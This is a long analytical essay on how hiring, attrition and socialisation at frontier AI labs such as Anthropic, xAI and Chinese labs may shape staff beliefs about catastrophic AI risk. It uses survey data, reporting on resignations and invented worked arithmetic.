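# How speed-first and Chinese AI labs choose their staff, and what this does to their view of risk

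## How hiring can shape what a lab's staff believe about risk

Frontier labs, the companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day, compete for researchers but look for different things in them. Anthropic, a San Francisco company that presents safety as its reason for existing, asks applicants for commitment to that mission. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which took the name SpaceXAI after merging with SpaceX in February 2026, asks for extreme effort and loyalty. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has hired established researchers away from rivals with very high pay. The Chinese labs are the closest to the frontier outside the West. DeepSeek built its research team from young graduates trained in China, while ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot have relied more on returnees, Chinese researchers who came back after studying or working abroad.

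People at these companies also talk very differently about catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI kills most of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Evan Hubinger, a science lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). As of July 2025, DeepSeek's leaders did not discuss extreme risks at all, according to *Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit.

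Hiring is one possible explanation for the difference. The link is easy to see at Anthropic, where mission screening, which means choosing applicants partly by whether they share the organisation's purpose, comes close to choosing them by their beliefs. It is much less obvious at a speed-first lab, meaning one whose leaders present fast delivery as the main virtue of its staff. Tests of stamina or coding skill include no questions about extinction, so it is unclear whether they can determine what most of the staff take for granted about how dangerous AI is and what anyone should do about it.

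### Four routes

Hiring can affect this internal consensus through which candidates a lab draws on, how it chooses among them, who later leaves, and what newcomers pick up from colleagues.

The source pool is everyone a lab recruits from, before it rejects anyone, and pools differ in their views on risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A lab that recruits through safety fellowships would therefore hire staff with quite different views from those at a lab that recruits product engineers, even if the two ran identical interviews. The exact gap is unreliable, because only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the few safety researchers in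 the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

The evidence on the hiring pool is even weaker for China. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and those with exposure to Chinese AI circles reported widespread doubt that AI could improve itself explosively. One of them, a professor from China, described the country's AI companies as "very application oriented". If these impressions are right, a lab that hires only researchers who have studied and worked entirely at Chinese institutions may end up with a sceptical staff without intending to. But they are the impressions of a handful of people, and the interviewers call their international findings speculative.

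Among American labs, the hiring pool should explain less of the difference in what staff believe about risk, because these companies hire "from the same small pool of researchers", according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. They can still attract different parts of that pool, because researchers decide where to apply. Pay alone can change who applies. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

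A hiring filter is any rule or habit, stated or not, that favors some kinds of applicants over others. Examples include mission screening and a preference for people who have worked at a rival or who will work through the weekend.

Staff departures change the mix of views about risk at a lab when people with some views leave more often than others. Worried researchers may resign from a lab they consider reckless, and sceptics may tire of a lab where colleagues often talk about extinction. Much of the movement between labs has other causes, such as pay, computing power and the freedom to pursue a favoured technical approach. These departures leave the balance of opinion roughly unchanged, unless the people who care most about those things also hold distinctive views on risk.

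Newcomers also learn from the people around them. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encourage discussion of AI systems that automate AI research, and that their coworkers tend to hold similar views. One attributed his outlook to watching, from the inside, confident predictions of a slowdown fail every couple of years. Academics described the opposite pressure, saying that a colleague who raises such scenarios risks looking like a crackpot. But lab interviewees also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. The interviews therefore contain evidence of both selection and learning, with no way to tell how much each contributes.

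### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show how large these effects could be. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that a share *p* of applicants worry about catastrophic risk. A lab accepts each unworried applicant with probability *q*, and each worried applicant with probability *rq*, so that *r* is the advantage the filter gives to worry. From *N* applicants the lab then hires *pN × rq* worried people and *(1 − p)N × q* others. Both *N* and *q* cancel, which leaves:

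**worried share of hires = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)**

If 30% of a lab's applicants worry about risk and its hiring filter passes them at twice the rate of everyone else (*r* = 2), they make up 46% of hires. If the filter is neutral and passes both groups at the same rate (*r* = 1), they make up 30%. A second lab with a neutral filter, but with only 10% of applicants worried, would end up with 10% of its hires worried, without having screened anyone for beliefs. Its filter would have to favour worried applicants almost fourfold to reach 30%, and nearly eightfold to reach 46%.

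Because *q* drops out of the formula, being selective makes opinions among a lab's staff more uniform only if the selection favours one side. A lab that accepts one applicant in a thousand does not have more uniform opinions among its staff than a lab that accepts one in five just because it is more selective.

Suppose a lab selects for appetite for very long hours, accepting people who have it five times as often as people who don't. If the appetite is equally common among worried and unworried applicants, *r* is 1 and the filter doesn't change the proportion who are worried, however strict it is. If 20% of worried applicants have it and 40% of the others do, *r* falls to about 0.7, and a pool in which 30% are worried yields a group of hires in which 23% are. So selecting for another trait can shift what the staff believe about risk, but only if that trait is correlated with views on risk.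 Even then, the shift in this example is smaller than the one from a change of pool.

Knowledge of the safety literature seems to be one trait that correlates with views on risk. In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. (It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation.) The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a recruiter who tests only engineering skill might lose a few of them. This doesn't show which way the causation runs, since people who already worry have more reason to read about alignment, but a correlation is enough for hiring to change the mix of views among staff. Whether stamina,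 loyalty or youth also correlates with views on risk is a separate empirical question, and intuition is a poor guide to it. For example, a person who expects AI to transform the world within five years might be terrified by the prospect and also willing to sleep at the office.

The same arithmetic applies to attrition. If 46% of a lab's hires are worried, and 20% of the worried and 10% of the others leave each year, the worried make up 38% of the hires who remain after three years. Staff can also change their minds after they join. Suppose a lab doesn't filter for beliefs, hires from the pool in which 30% are worried, and its existing staff persuade a fifth of the unworried newcomers. Then 44% of the newcomers end up worried, which would be hard to distinguish in a staff survey from the 46% that a twofold filter produces. To attribute a lab's outlook to hiring, a researcher would need to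 know what the staff believed when they joined.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

Organisational psychologists have studied a related problem for four decades. Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that the attributes of an organisation's people determine how it behaves. Under the attraction-selection-attrition theory, as Jackson and Chung (2008) summarise it in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, similar people are drawn to an organisation, it selects others like them, and those who don't fit leave. *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, an account from the Fox School of Business, adds that newcomers spend up to a year judging whether they fit.

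Employers differ in the way the theory predicts. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that personality varied with both employer and industry. Any of the four routes could produce such differences, though, and few studies have tested the steps separately. *Do the People Make the Place?* (Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cite the theory. It found 77 studies that based hypotheses on the theory and tested some part of it, and only one that directly tested whether the process makes staff alike.

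The results on individual steps are not fully consistent. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, a different paper from *Do Birds of a Feather*, tracked personality over several waves of data. It found that selection did most to make people within an organisation similar, while attraction did most to make organisations different from one another. That fits the invented numbers, in which the biggest gaps between labs came from who applied. But *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test, looked at subjects who had offers from two organisations and found only weak support for attraction. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organisation and those who chose the other.

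These findings concern personality, which is another problem in applying them to AI labs. Views on AI risk may be easier to filter for, since a recruiter can ask about them, but they are also easier to fake in an interview and to change afterwards. The theory makes it plausible that the source pool, the filter and attrition shape a staff's outlook. It does not cover what newcomers learn from colleagues, or estimate the size of any of these effects at Anthropic or DeepSeek.

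### Belief, speech and conduct

What a lab's staff believe about risk can differ from what they say in public and from what the company does. Discussions of a lab's "view of risk" often treat the three as one, but each needs its own evidence.

Beliefs are the hardest to observe, but private messages give some evidence of them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. An Anthropic employee responded in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported the message and drew on a dozen employees at several companies. A dozen people who agree to talk to a journalist are unlikely to be typical of the thousands who work at these companies.

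Anonymous surveys are better in principle. The largest come from AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine learning researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the 1,489 people in the group's December 2024 survey gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18%, that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The answers depend on wording. In the 2022 round, according to Fortune (2026), the typical answer was 5% for AI in general and 10% for humans losing control of it, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could bring about such an outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a later round because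 he thought many of the questions presupposed an existential threat. A more basic problem for comparing labs is that the surveys give results for the whole field rather than by employer.

Public statements about AI risk are plentiful, but they can understate or overstate what the speaker believes. Coxon claimed that executives admit to more fear in private than they do to the press. Critics suspect the opposite, that talk of doom is a way to advertise how powerful the products are. Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people often dismiss the warnings for this reason. A resignation is stronger evidence than an interview because the speaker has to give something up, but it shows only one person's judgement. A signed letter shows support for a particular text. The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US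 government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, which people could favour even if their estimates of the danger were quite different.

Public silence is the weakest evidence of what a lab's staff believe about risk. OpenAI once required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, and dropped the policy after an outcry in 2024, according to The Information. In China, pressure to stay quiet can come from the state. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. A DeepSeek researcher who worried about extinction would have little opportunity to say so in public, so outsiders could not tell them apart from a colleague who never thought about it.

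The best records are of labs' conduct, such as published safety policies, test results, and decisions to release or hold back a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on such things, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade. Its questionnaire goes to the companies and covers matters like whistleblowing rules and outside testing before release, so the grades are weak evidence of what employees think. Conduct is also an unreliable guide to belief. Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, yet both run companies that build AI. In posts quoted by TheWrap, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, attributed this to commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers are in the race. If he is right, a lab could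 hire only worried people and still move fast.

A survey that put the same questions about risk to random samples of staff at each lab would settle much of the matter, but no published one appears to exist. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current and four former frontier-lab researchers, but did not choose them at random or break down the answers by lab. Of the 272 specialists who ranked AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nine worked at frontier AI companies. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports what 51 respondents from labs, universities and civil society thought labs should do. The closest thing to a cross-lab staff survey is one that AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has opened to people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Staff at Chinese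 labs are not eligible. The survey covers obstacles to speaking up rather than estimates of danger, and AIWI has said it will not compare companies.

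## Anthropic: hiring for agreement with a safety mission

Anthropic openly practises mission screening, so it is the natural comparison for the other labs. Former OpenAI employees founded it as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

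The filing also says that once Anthropic lists its shares, employees other than the founders will receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with the power to appoint most of the board. The beliefs of the people Anthropic hires could therefore eventually affect who controls the company and how it is run.

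### What Anthropic asks applicants

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven values. One makes the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". Another asks staff to take seriously both the unprecedented risks of AI and its unprecedented benefits, and a third commits the company to a "race to the top" in which developers compete to build the safest systems. An applicant who thinks that AI is dangerous and that nobody should be building it would share the concern about risk in these values, but not the strategy of competing to build safer systems.

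Anthropic's interviewers ask technical applicants what motivates them, and other applicants what draws them to the work. The company is much less particular about prior training, and about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined.

Nick Lewis, who runs recruiting for Anthropic's sales and marketing side, said in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that the company is comfortable turning away "even top-tier talent" who don't connect with its mission and values. Candidates for every role have a culture interview. Interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and several stages of training. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helps draft job descriptions and interview plans but doesn't make hiring decisions.

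Most of the detail about the culture interview comes from candidates and former staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that employees need a nomination to conduct it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. The questions may vary because Anthropic suggests them to interviewers without fully scripting them, according to a former employee. In an unverified post on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, one person claimed that they had said they would not be happy with worthless stock, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

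A reviewer on the employer-review site Glassdoor thought the interviewers cared deeply about whether candidates could reason seriously about the risks and benefits of advanced AI. Interview-preparation companies give similar accounts. Exponent says interviewers may spend several minutes probing a single answer, and IGotAnOffer advises candidates to challenge Anthropic's methods rather than echo its manifestos. If that advice is sound, the interview favours people who have thought about the mission over people who recite it. But candidates can rehearse scepticism too, and Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Good coaching would weaken the advantage that the interview gives to applicants who are worried about AI.

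Lewis's account establishes that Anthropic rejects candidates over the mission, but it is unclear whether the culture interviewer can veto a candidate or only advises the people who decide.

The stock question also tests whether a candidate would accept a heavy loss if the company judged a system too dangerous to continue with, which is narrower than testing whether they believe in catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could accept that loss and answer well, while someone who puts it at 50% but is counting on the shares to buy a house might answer badly.

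Anthropic seems to have added the stock question fairly recently. Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one", but two former employees told Axios that the interview did not originally include this question. Posts on Blind suggest that candidates were being asked it by 2025. The timing would fit Dario Amodei's reported worry about recruits who come for the money, since the shares were becoming valuable enough to attract them.

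### Why people stay

In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire put Anthropic's retention rate at 80% and called it the highest of any AI lab. Jackson (2025) explains in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* that this means 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. If they left at a steady rate, about 11% left each year.

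SignalFire's calculation probably covered not much more than a hundred people, since Anthropic's headcount grew from 85 to 300 within a year, apparently 2023 (Pasricha, *Pro Weekly*). In a group that small, ten more departures would have cut the retention rate to about 70%. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company now has more than 2,500 employees. The retention figure therefore covers early recruits to a much smaller company and is weak evidence about most of today's staff.

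SignalFire also reported that 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted, as did 95% of those offered sales and marketing jobs. It credited the mission for these rates in an article it wrote with Anthropic's own recruiter. Turning away uncommitted candidates before making offers would raise the acceptance rate, but so would a rising share price.

The same ambiguity affects Dario Amodei's claim that staff refused Meta's very large offers because of the mission. AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits 'Mission' for Staff Retention* reports that in 2026 he again cited the mission to explain why rivals had trouble hiring his staff. The retention rate can't support his claim about Meta, because the two-year periods it covers had ended by early 2025, before Meta made its best-known offers that summer.

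The rival explanation is that leaving would have been very expensive. Companies like Anthropic grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages, and anyone who resigns loses the unvested part. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in September 2023, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Fortune reported that investors had valued it at $965 billion by the time it confidentially filed for a listing in 2026. An employee who received $100,000 of shares at the first valuation would have had about $24 million at the second, ignoring new shares issued in between, which reduce the gain. Employees weighing an offer from Meta in 2025 couldn't know how far the price would rise, but they could see that it was rising. A large offer would have had to compensate them for giving up both their unvested shares and the chance of further growth.

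Anthropic's salaries don't show which of the two explanations is right. If employees valued the mission highly, the company should be able to pay them less than its rivals do, but it isn't obviously trying to. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* puts base salaries for Anthropic's staff software engineers, a senior grade, at $350,000 to $850,000. However, mission screening also leaves the company with fewer acceptable candidates, which pushes pay up even if employees do value the mission.

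Actually giving up the money is better evidence. Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. The share of ordinary employees who accept that offer would be better evidence about the staff than the founders' pledge is.

The listing should help show why employees stay, because it will change their financial incentives but not the mission. As long as shares are unvested or hard to sell, both explanations predict that people will stay. Once employees can sell, the financial reason to stay gets weaker, and an increase in resignations would suggest that it had been important. The result will be hard to interpret, because shares will continue to vest after the listing, restrictions on selling will expire in stages, and people who have become rich may leave for reasons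 unrelated to the mission. The share price may also fall. In October 2026 some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

Safe Superintelligence, the other prominent safety-branded lab, was started by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. Much less is public about how it chooses its staff. Axios reported that its chief executive left for Meta in 2025. This shows that a safety mission does not always keep people from leaving for Meta, though one departure is too few to estimate a retention rate.

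### What staff agree on, and what they don't

The best evidence of opinion inside Anthropic comes from Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, which relays his Wall Street Journal interview, adds that he was among the first people to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI.

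He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so if every candidate goes through the culture interview, he had passed it recently. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a separate Axios report from the one on hiring, that his first Anthropic shares would have vested two months later. That makes it hard to accuse him of trying to raise Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he was accusing OpenAI too, so he presumably stood to gain financially by keeping quiet.

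In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic had absorbed this but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon and gave the estimate of extinction risk described earlier. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

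Coxon, who had just quit, and a senior colleague who stayed agreed that AI might kill everyone and that the company could not yet prevent it, but they disagreed about whether to keep working there. Coxon argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone, that American labs could agree to coordinate their pace, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also thought that some of his colleagues' fear of competitors was exaggerated, and spoke of "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, citing the Associated Press, reports Anthropic's position that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but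 he expected that the pressure would eventually make it do so.

Two researchers can't speak for 2,500 people, although Hubinger did write "we". Someone who leads alignment research is also more likely to be worried than a colleague in sales, even if both passed the same culture interview. Anthropic expresses less worry to investors than either man does. Mowshowitz found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly in its share filing, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

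### A protection for costly decisions, or a reason to race

The case for the filter is that a safety-minded chief executive can't do much if the staff will revolt when caution costs them money. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for six months, employees who joined for the shares would have a reason to press for its release or leave for a lab that wasn't waiting. Employees who expected such a decision when they joined would be more likely to tolerate the delay, and the stock question selects for this tolerance. Amodei evidently thinks the character of the staff matters, since he said in February 2026 that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture.

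Anthropic has made decisions of this kind. It lost government contracts by refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, over safety concerns. But Axios points out that neither decision clearly cost the company money overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app topped the US app store charts. An employee who held shares through both episodes probably became much richer. The staff have never faced anything like the situation in the interview question, so their answers to it remain untested.

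Critics worry that the filter narrows the range of opinion and that it gives staff a justification for racing. Sceptics about catastrophe may do badly in the culture interview, and many people who think nobody should build superintelligence will never apply. This leaves unusually many staff who believe both that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic should be among those building it. Together, those beliefs make it easy to defend moving fast. Stanciuc calls the result a trap, in which nobody thinks they can stop alone because stopping would leave the lead to whoever worries least.

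Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Take 100 suitable researchers, of whom 60 are not worried about catastrophe, 20 are worried but want a careful lab at the frontier, and 20 are worried and want no lab there. Everyone in the first two groups applies to a safety-branded lab, but only five of the last group do. If worried applicants pass the interview at twice the rate of the others, about 45% of those hired are worried, slightly more than the 40% among the original researchers. But the worried researchers were evenly divided about whether a careful lab should be at the frontier, while the worried hires favour it by four to one. That imbalance comes entirely from who applied, so asking sceptical questions in the interview, or welcoming sceptical answers, would not remove it.

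Hubinger's reply is some evidence against the charge of conformity, since he publicly agreed with a colleague who had just denounced their employer. It is weaker evidence against the charge about racing, because he stayed at the company. But the hiring filter can't be what makes a lab race, because Coxon accused OpenAI of the same conduct while claiming that many of its staff had not grasped the danger. If he is right about both companies, selecting worried people changed how Anthropic's staff explain the race to themselves more than whether the company took part.

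## xAI: hiring for effort and loyalty

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He has continued to warn about AI since, and publicly expresses about as much worry as Anthropic's leaders. But he doesn't seem to choose staff for their concern about AI's dangers. His calls for applicants ask for evidence of exceptional ability and don't mention those dangers. Current and former staff say the job also takes extreme effort, and some reporting on SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, describes devotion to Musk as another requirement.

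### From an ultimatum to three bullet points

Musk's best-known test of staff predates xAI. He bought Twitter in October 2022, laid off about half of its employees, and on 16 November told the rest that they would need to be "extremely hardcore", which meant working long hours at high intensity. Anyone who didn't click "yes" on an online form by the next afternoon would leave with three months' severance pay. In all, Twitter lost roughly 80% of its workforce within months of the purchase, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

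The ultimatum applied to people Twitter had already hired, so it changed the staff through attrition. Musk asked for effort, not agreement with his opinions, and people had various reasons to say yes. For example, an engineer whose work visa depended on the job might have agreed without any enthusiasm for Musk.

Twitter, which Musk renamed X, then recruited similarly. *The secret, insider's guide on how to get hired* (Robison, 2024) describes a company that put coding skill ahead of credentials and suited people who were bored with big technology firms and unafraid of instability. xAI bought X in March 2025, bringing the two workforces into one company.

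In July 2025 Musk abolished the job title "researcher" at xAI and made everyone an engineer. He called "researcher" a relic of academia and complained that having both titles created two tiers of engineers. The change itself means little, since Anthropic and OpenAI also give many researchers and engineers a shared title. His explanation might have put off some academics, but that would hardly have changed the mix of views on risk, because academics in Field's survey were only slightly more worried than people in industry.

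Musk gave the clearest account of what xAI wants from applicants in a May 2026 post, which Financial Express reproduces in *‘Smart humans figure it out fast’*. He invited "world-class engineers/physicists" to apply even if they had no experience in AI, and asked them to email about three bullet points showing evidence of exceptional ability. He had already used this format at Tesla, where in January he asked candidates for the chip team to describe the hardest technical problems they had solved. *Elon Musk bans résumés and cover letters in hiring* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he was still recruiting for the team this way in April. By August, he was also asking for three bullet points from the engineers, electricians and plumbers who would build SpaceX's data centres (Fortune, 2026).

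Musk says he personally reviews every application that passes a "sanity check", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Now Reading All SpaceX Job Applications Himself*. This is feasible because the application emails are short. In an invented example where 50,000 people apply and the check removes nine in ten, Musk could read the remaining 5,000 emails in about 42 hours, at half a minute each. But the check would then account for most of the rejections, and it is unclear who carries it out or what they look for.

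In *‘Don’t look at the résumé’* (Munis, 2026), Musk admits that impressive credentials have swayed him and advises recruiters to trust their conversation with the candidate instead. He interviewed the first few thousand SpaceX employees himself. An interviewer who relies on conversation may favour people who think as he does, which is the mechanism Schneider's theory describes. Whether this affects views on AI risk depends on what the interviews cover, and Musk's public advice concerns technical ability.

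In Field's survey, people who had read less about AI safety were less concerned. People with no experience in AI have probably read less about it than specialists have, so Musk's call for outsiders might bring in a less worried group. However, Anthropic also hires many people from outside AI. The more important difference is that Anthropic interviews them about its mission, which xAI is not known to do.

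The merger with SpaceX may also have narrowed the pool of candidates. Newmoney's *Θέλετε να δουλέψετε στη SpaceX;*, a Greek article based on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that SpaceX requires recruits to have US citizenship or a green card because rocket technology falls under US arms rules. If SpaceX applies this requirement to its AI staff, it shuts out many foreign researchers working in the United States on temporary visas.

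### Who left

Musk's eleven co-founders had worked at companies such as Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, unlike the outsiders he was asking for in 2026. One of them, Jimmy Ba, co-wrote the paper on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. The Next Web calls the paper the most cited in AI.

Kyle Kosic left for OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, followed in August 2025, saying he would start an investment firm to support AI safety research. Greg Yang left in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) reports that Yang thought he had caught the disease long before, but noticed symptoms only after "building xAI" had weakened his immune system.

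Tony Wu and Ba resigned within about a day of each other in February 2026, just after SpaceX bought xAI. Wu, who led work on reasoning, said it was time for his next chapter. The Next Web reports that Ba, who led AI safety, left amid tensions over demands to improve the models' performance, but he said he was proud of the team and would remain its friend. He also predicted that 2026 would probably be the most consequential year yet for "the future of our species", so he evidently took the effects of advanced AI seriously, though he did not say that xAI was handling them badly.

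*Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that nine of the eleven co-founders had left by the middle of March. One of them was Toby Pohlen. Only weeks earlier, Musk had put him in charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. xAI reportedly paused the project. The last two co-founders, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, were gone by 28 March. In February, Observer had named Kroiss and Guodong Zhang as the co-founders helping to lead xAI's reorganisation, so even the people Musk chose for that job left within seven weeks.

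Less senior staff were leaving too. The Information counted more than 50 departures of researchers and engineers between February and May, though it is hard to say how unusual that was without knowing how many xAI employed. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on audio models, complained that every AI lab was building the same thing and called it boring. He also told NBC News that he had regularly worked 12-hour days, including weekends and holidays. Mike Liberatore, xAI's finance chief for three months in 2025, said he worked more than 120 hours a week, and some staff have posted about shifts of 19 and 36 hours.

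Musk described some of the departures as his decision. He wrote in February that reorganising xAI had "required parting ways with some people", and told staff that some employees suit the early stage of a company better than later ones. The departures are therefore harder to interpret, because people whom Musk pushed out did not necessarily object to anything. Babuschkin is the only founder whose stated reason for leaving concerns AI safety, and he left on good terms.

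The Next Web infers that xAI's problems were organisational, because the founders left when the company had plenty of money and computing power. That seems plausible, but the founders' finances might also have mattered. SpaceX paid for xAI in shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. If the founders' shares vested over four years, as is common at startups, those who joined in 2023 would have earned most of them by early 2026, and would have given up much less by leaving than a recent recruit would.

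### Rebuilding the company

On 13 March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. He admitted that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. He and a colleague also began going through old applications to find promising people xAI had rejected, and he apologised to those who had been turned down or never got an interview. Musk evidently thought the old hiring process had excluded good people, but he did not say whether it had relied too heavily on credentials or had some other fault.

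xAI also hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, and later in 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor outright. An acquisition brings in a whole workforce that another company selected, so Musk's three bullet points had no part in choosing those people. How much Cursor's staff changed opinion at xAI would depend on how many stayed and how closely they worked with Musk's existing teams.

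Musk also replaced several leaders of the data centre team with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. He may have wanted people he already trusted. But the change followed concerns about civil engineering, so he may have wanted people with a record of managing large construction projects.

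The rebuilding had not closed the gap by the end of the year. In August Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). SpaceX was renting its data-centre chips to Anthropic and Google. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* puts Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. It also reports that in November Mike Nicolls, president of the AI division, told staff they were falling behind Anthropic.

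In the same period, Musk warned that he would fire people who wasted GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that he called such waste "a betrayal of your team" and wanted GPU use justified every week. He reportedly also cared more about revenue per GPU than about benchmark scores. Judging GPU use by revenue would make safety research hard to justify, because it needs GPUs and brings in no direct revenue, although there are no reports of anyone at xAI losing access to chips for this reason.

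SpaceX ended its AI companions project in September and moved the engineers on another project, Digital Optimus, to Grok's core abilities. In November it laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. By then the AI division was called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Some of those who left had no choice, so it is again hard to judge loyalty by who remained.

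### Is loyalty really a criterion?

No public statement of xAI's hiring criteria mentions loyalty. In his May 2026 post, Musk asked only for evidence of ability. SpaceX's head of human resources gave three criteria in the World Economic Forum's *SpaceX employees are instructed to hire people 'better than themselves'* (2017): passion, drive and talent. "Passion" could include enthusiasm for Musk, but it could just as well mean enthusiasm for rockets.

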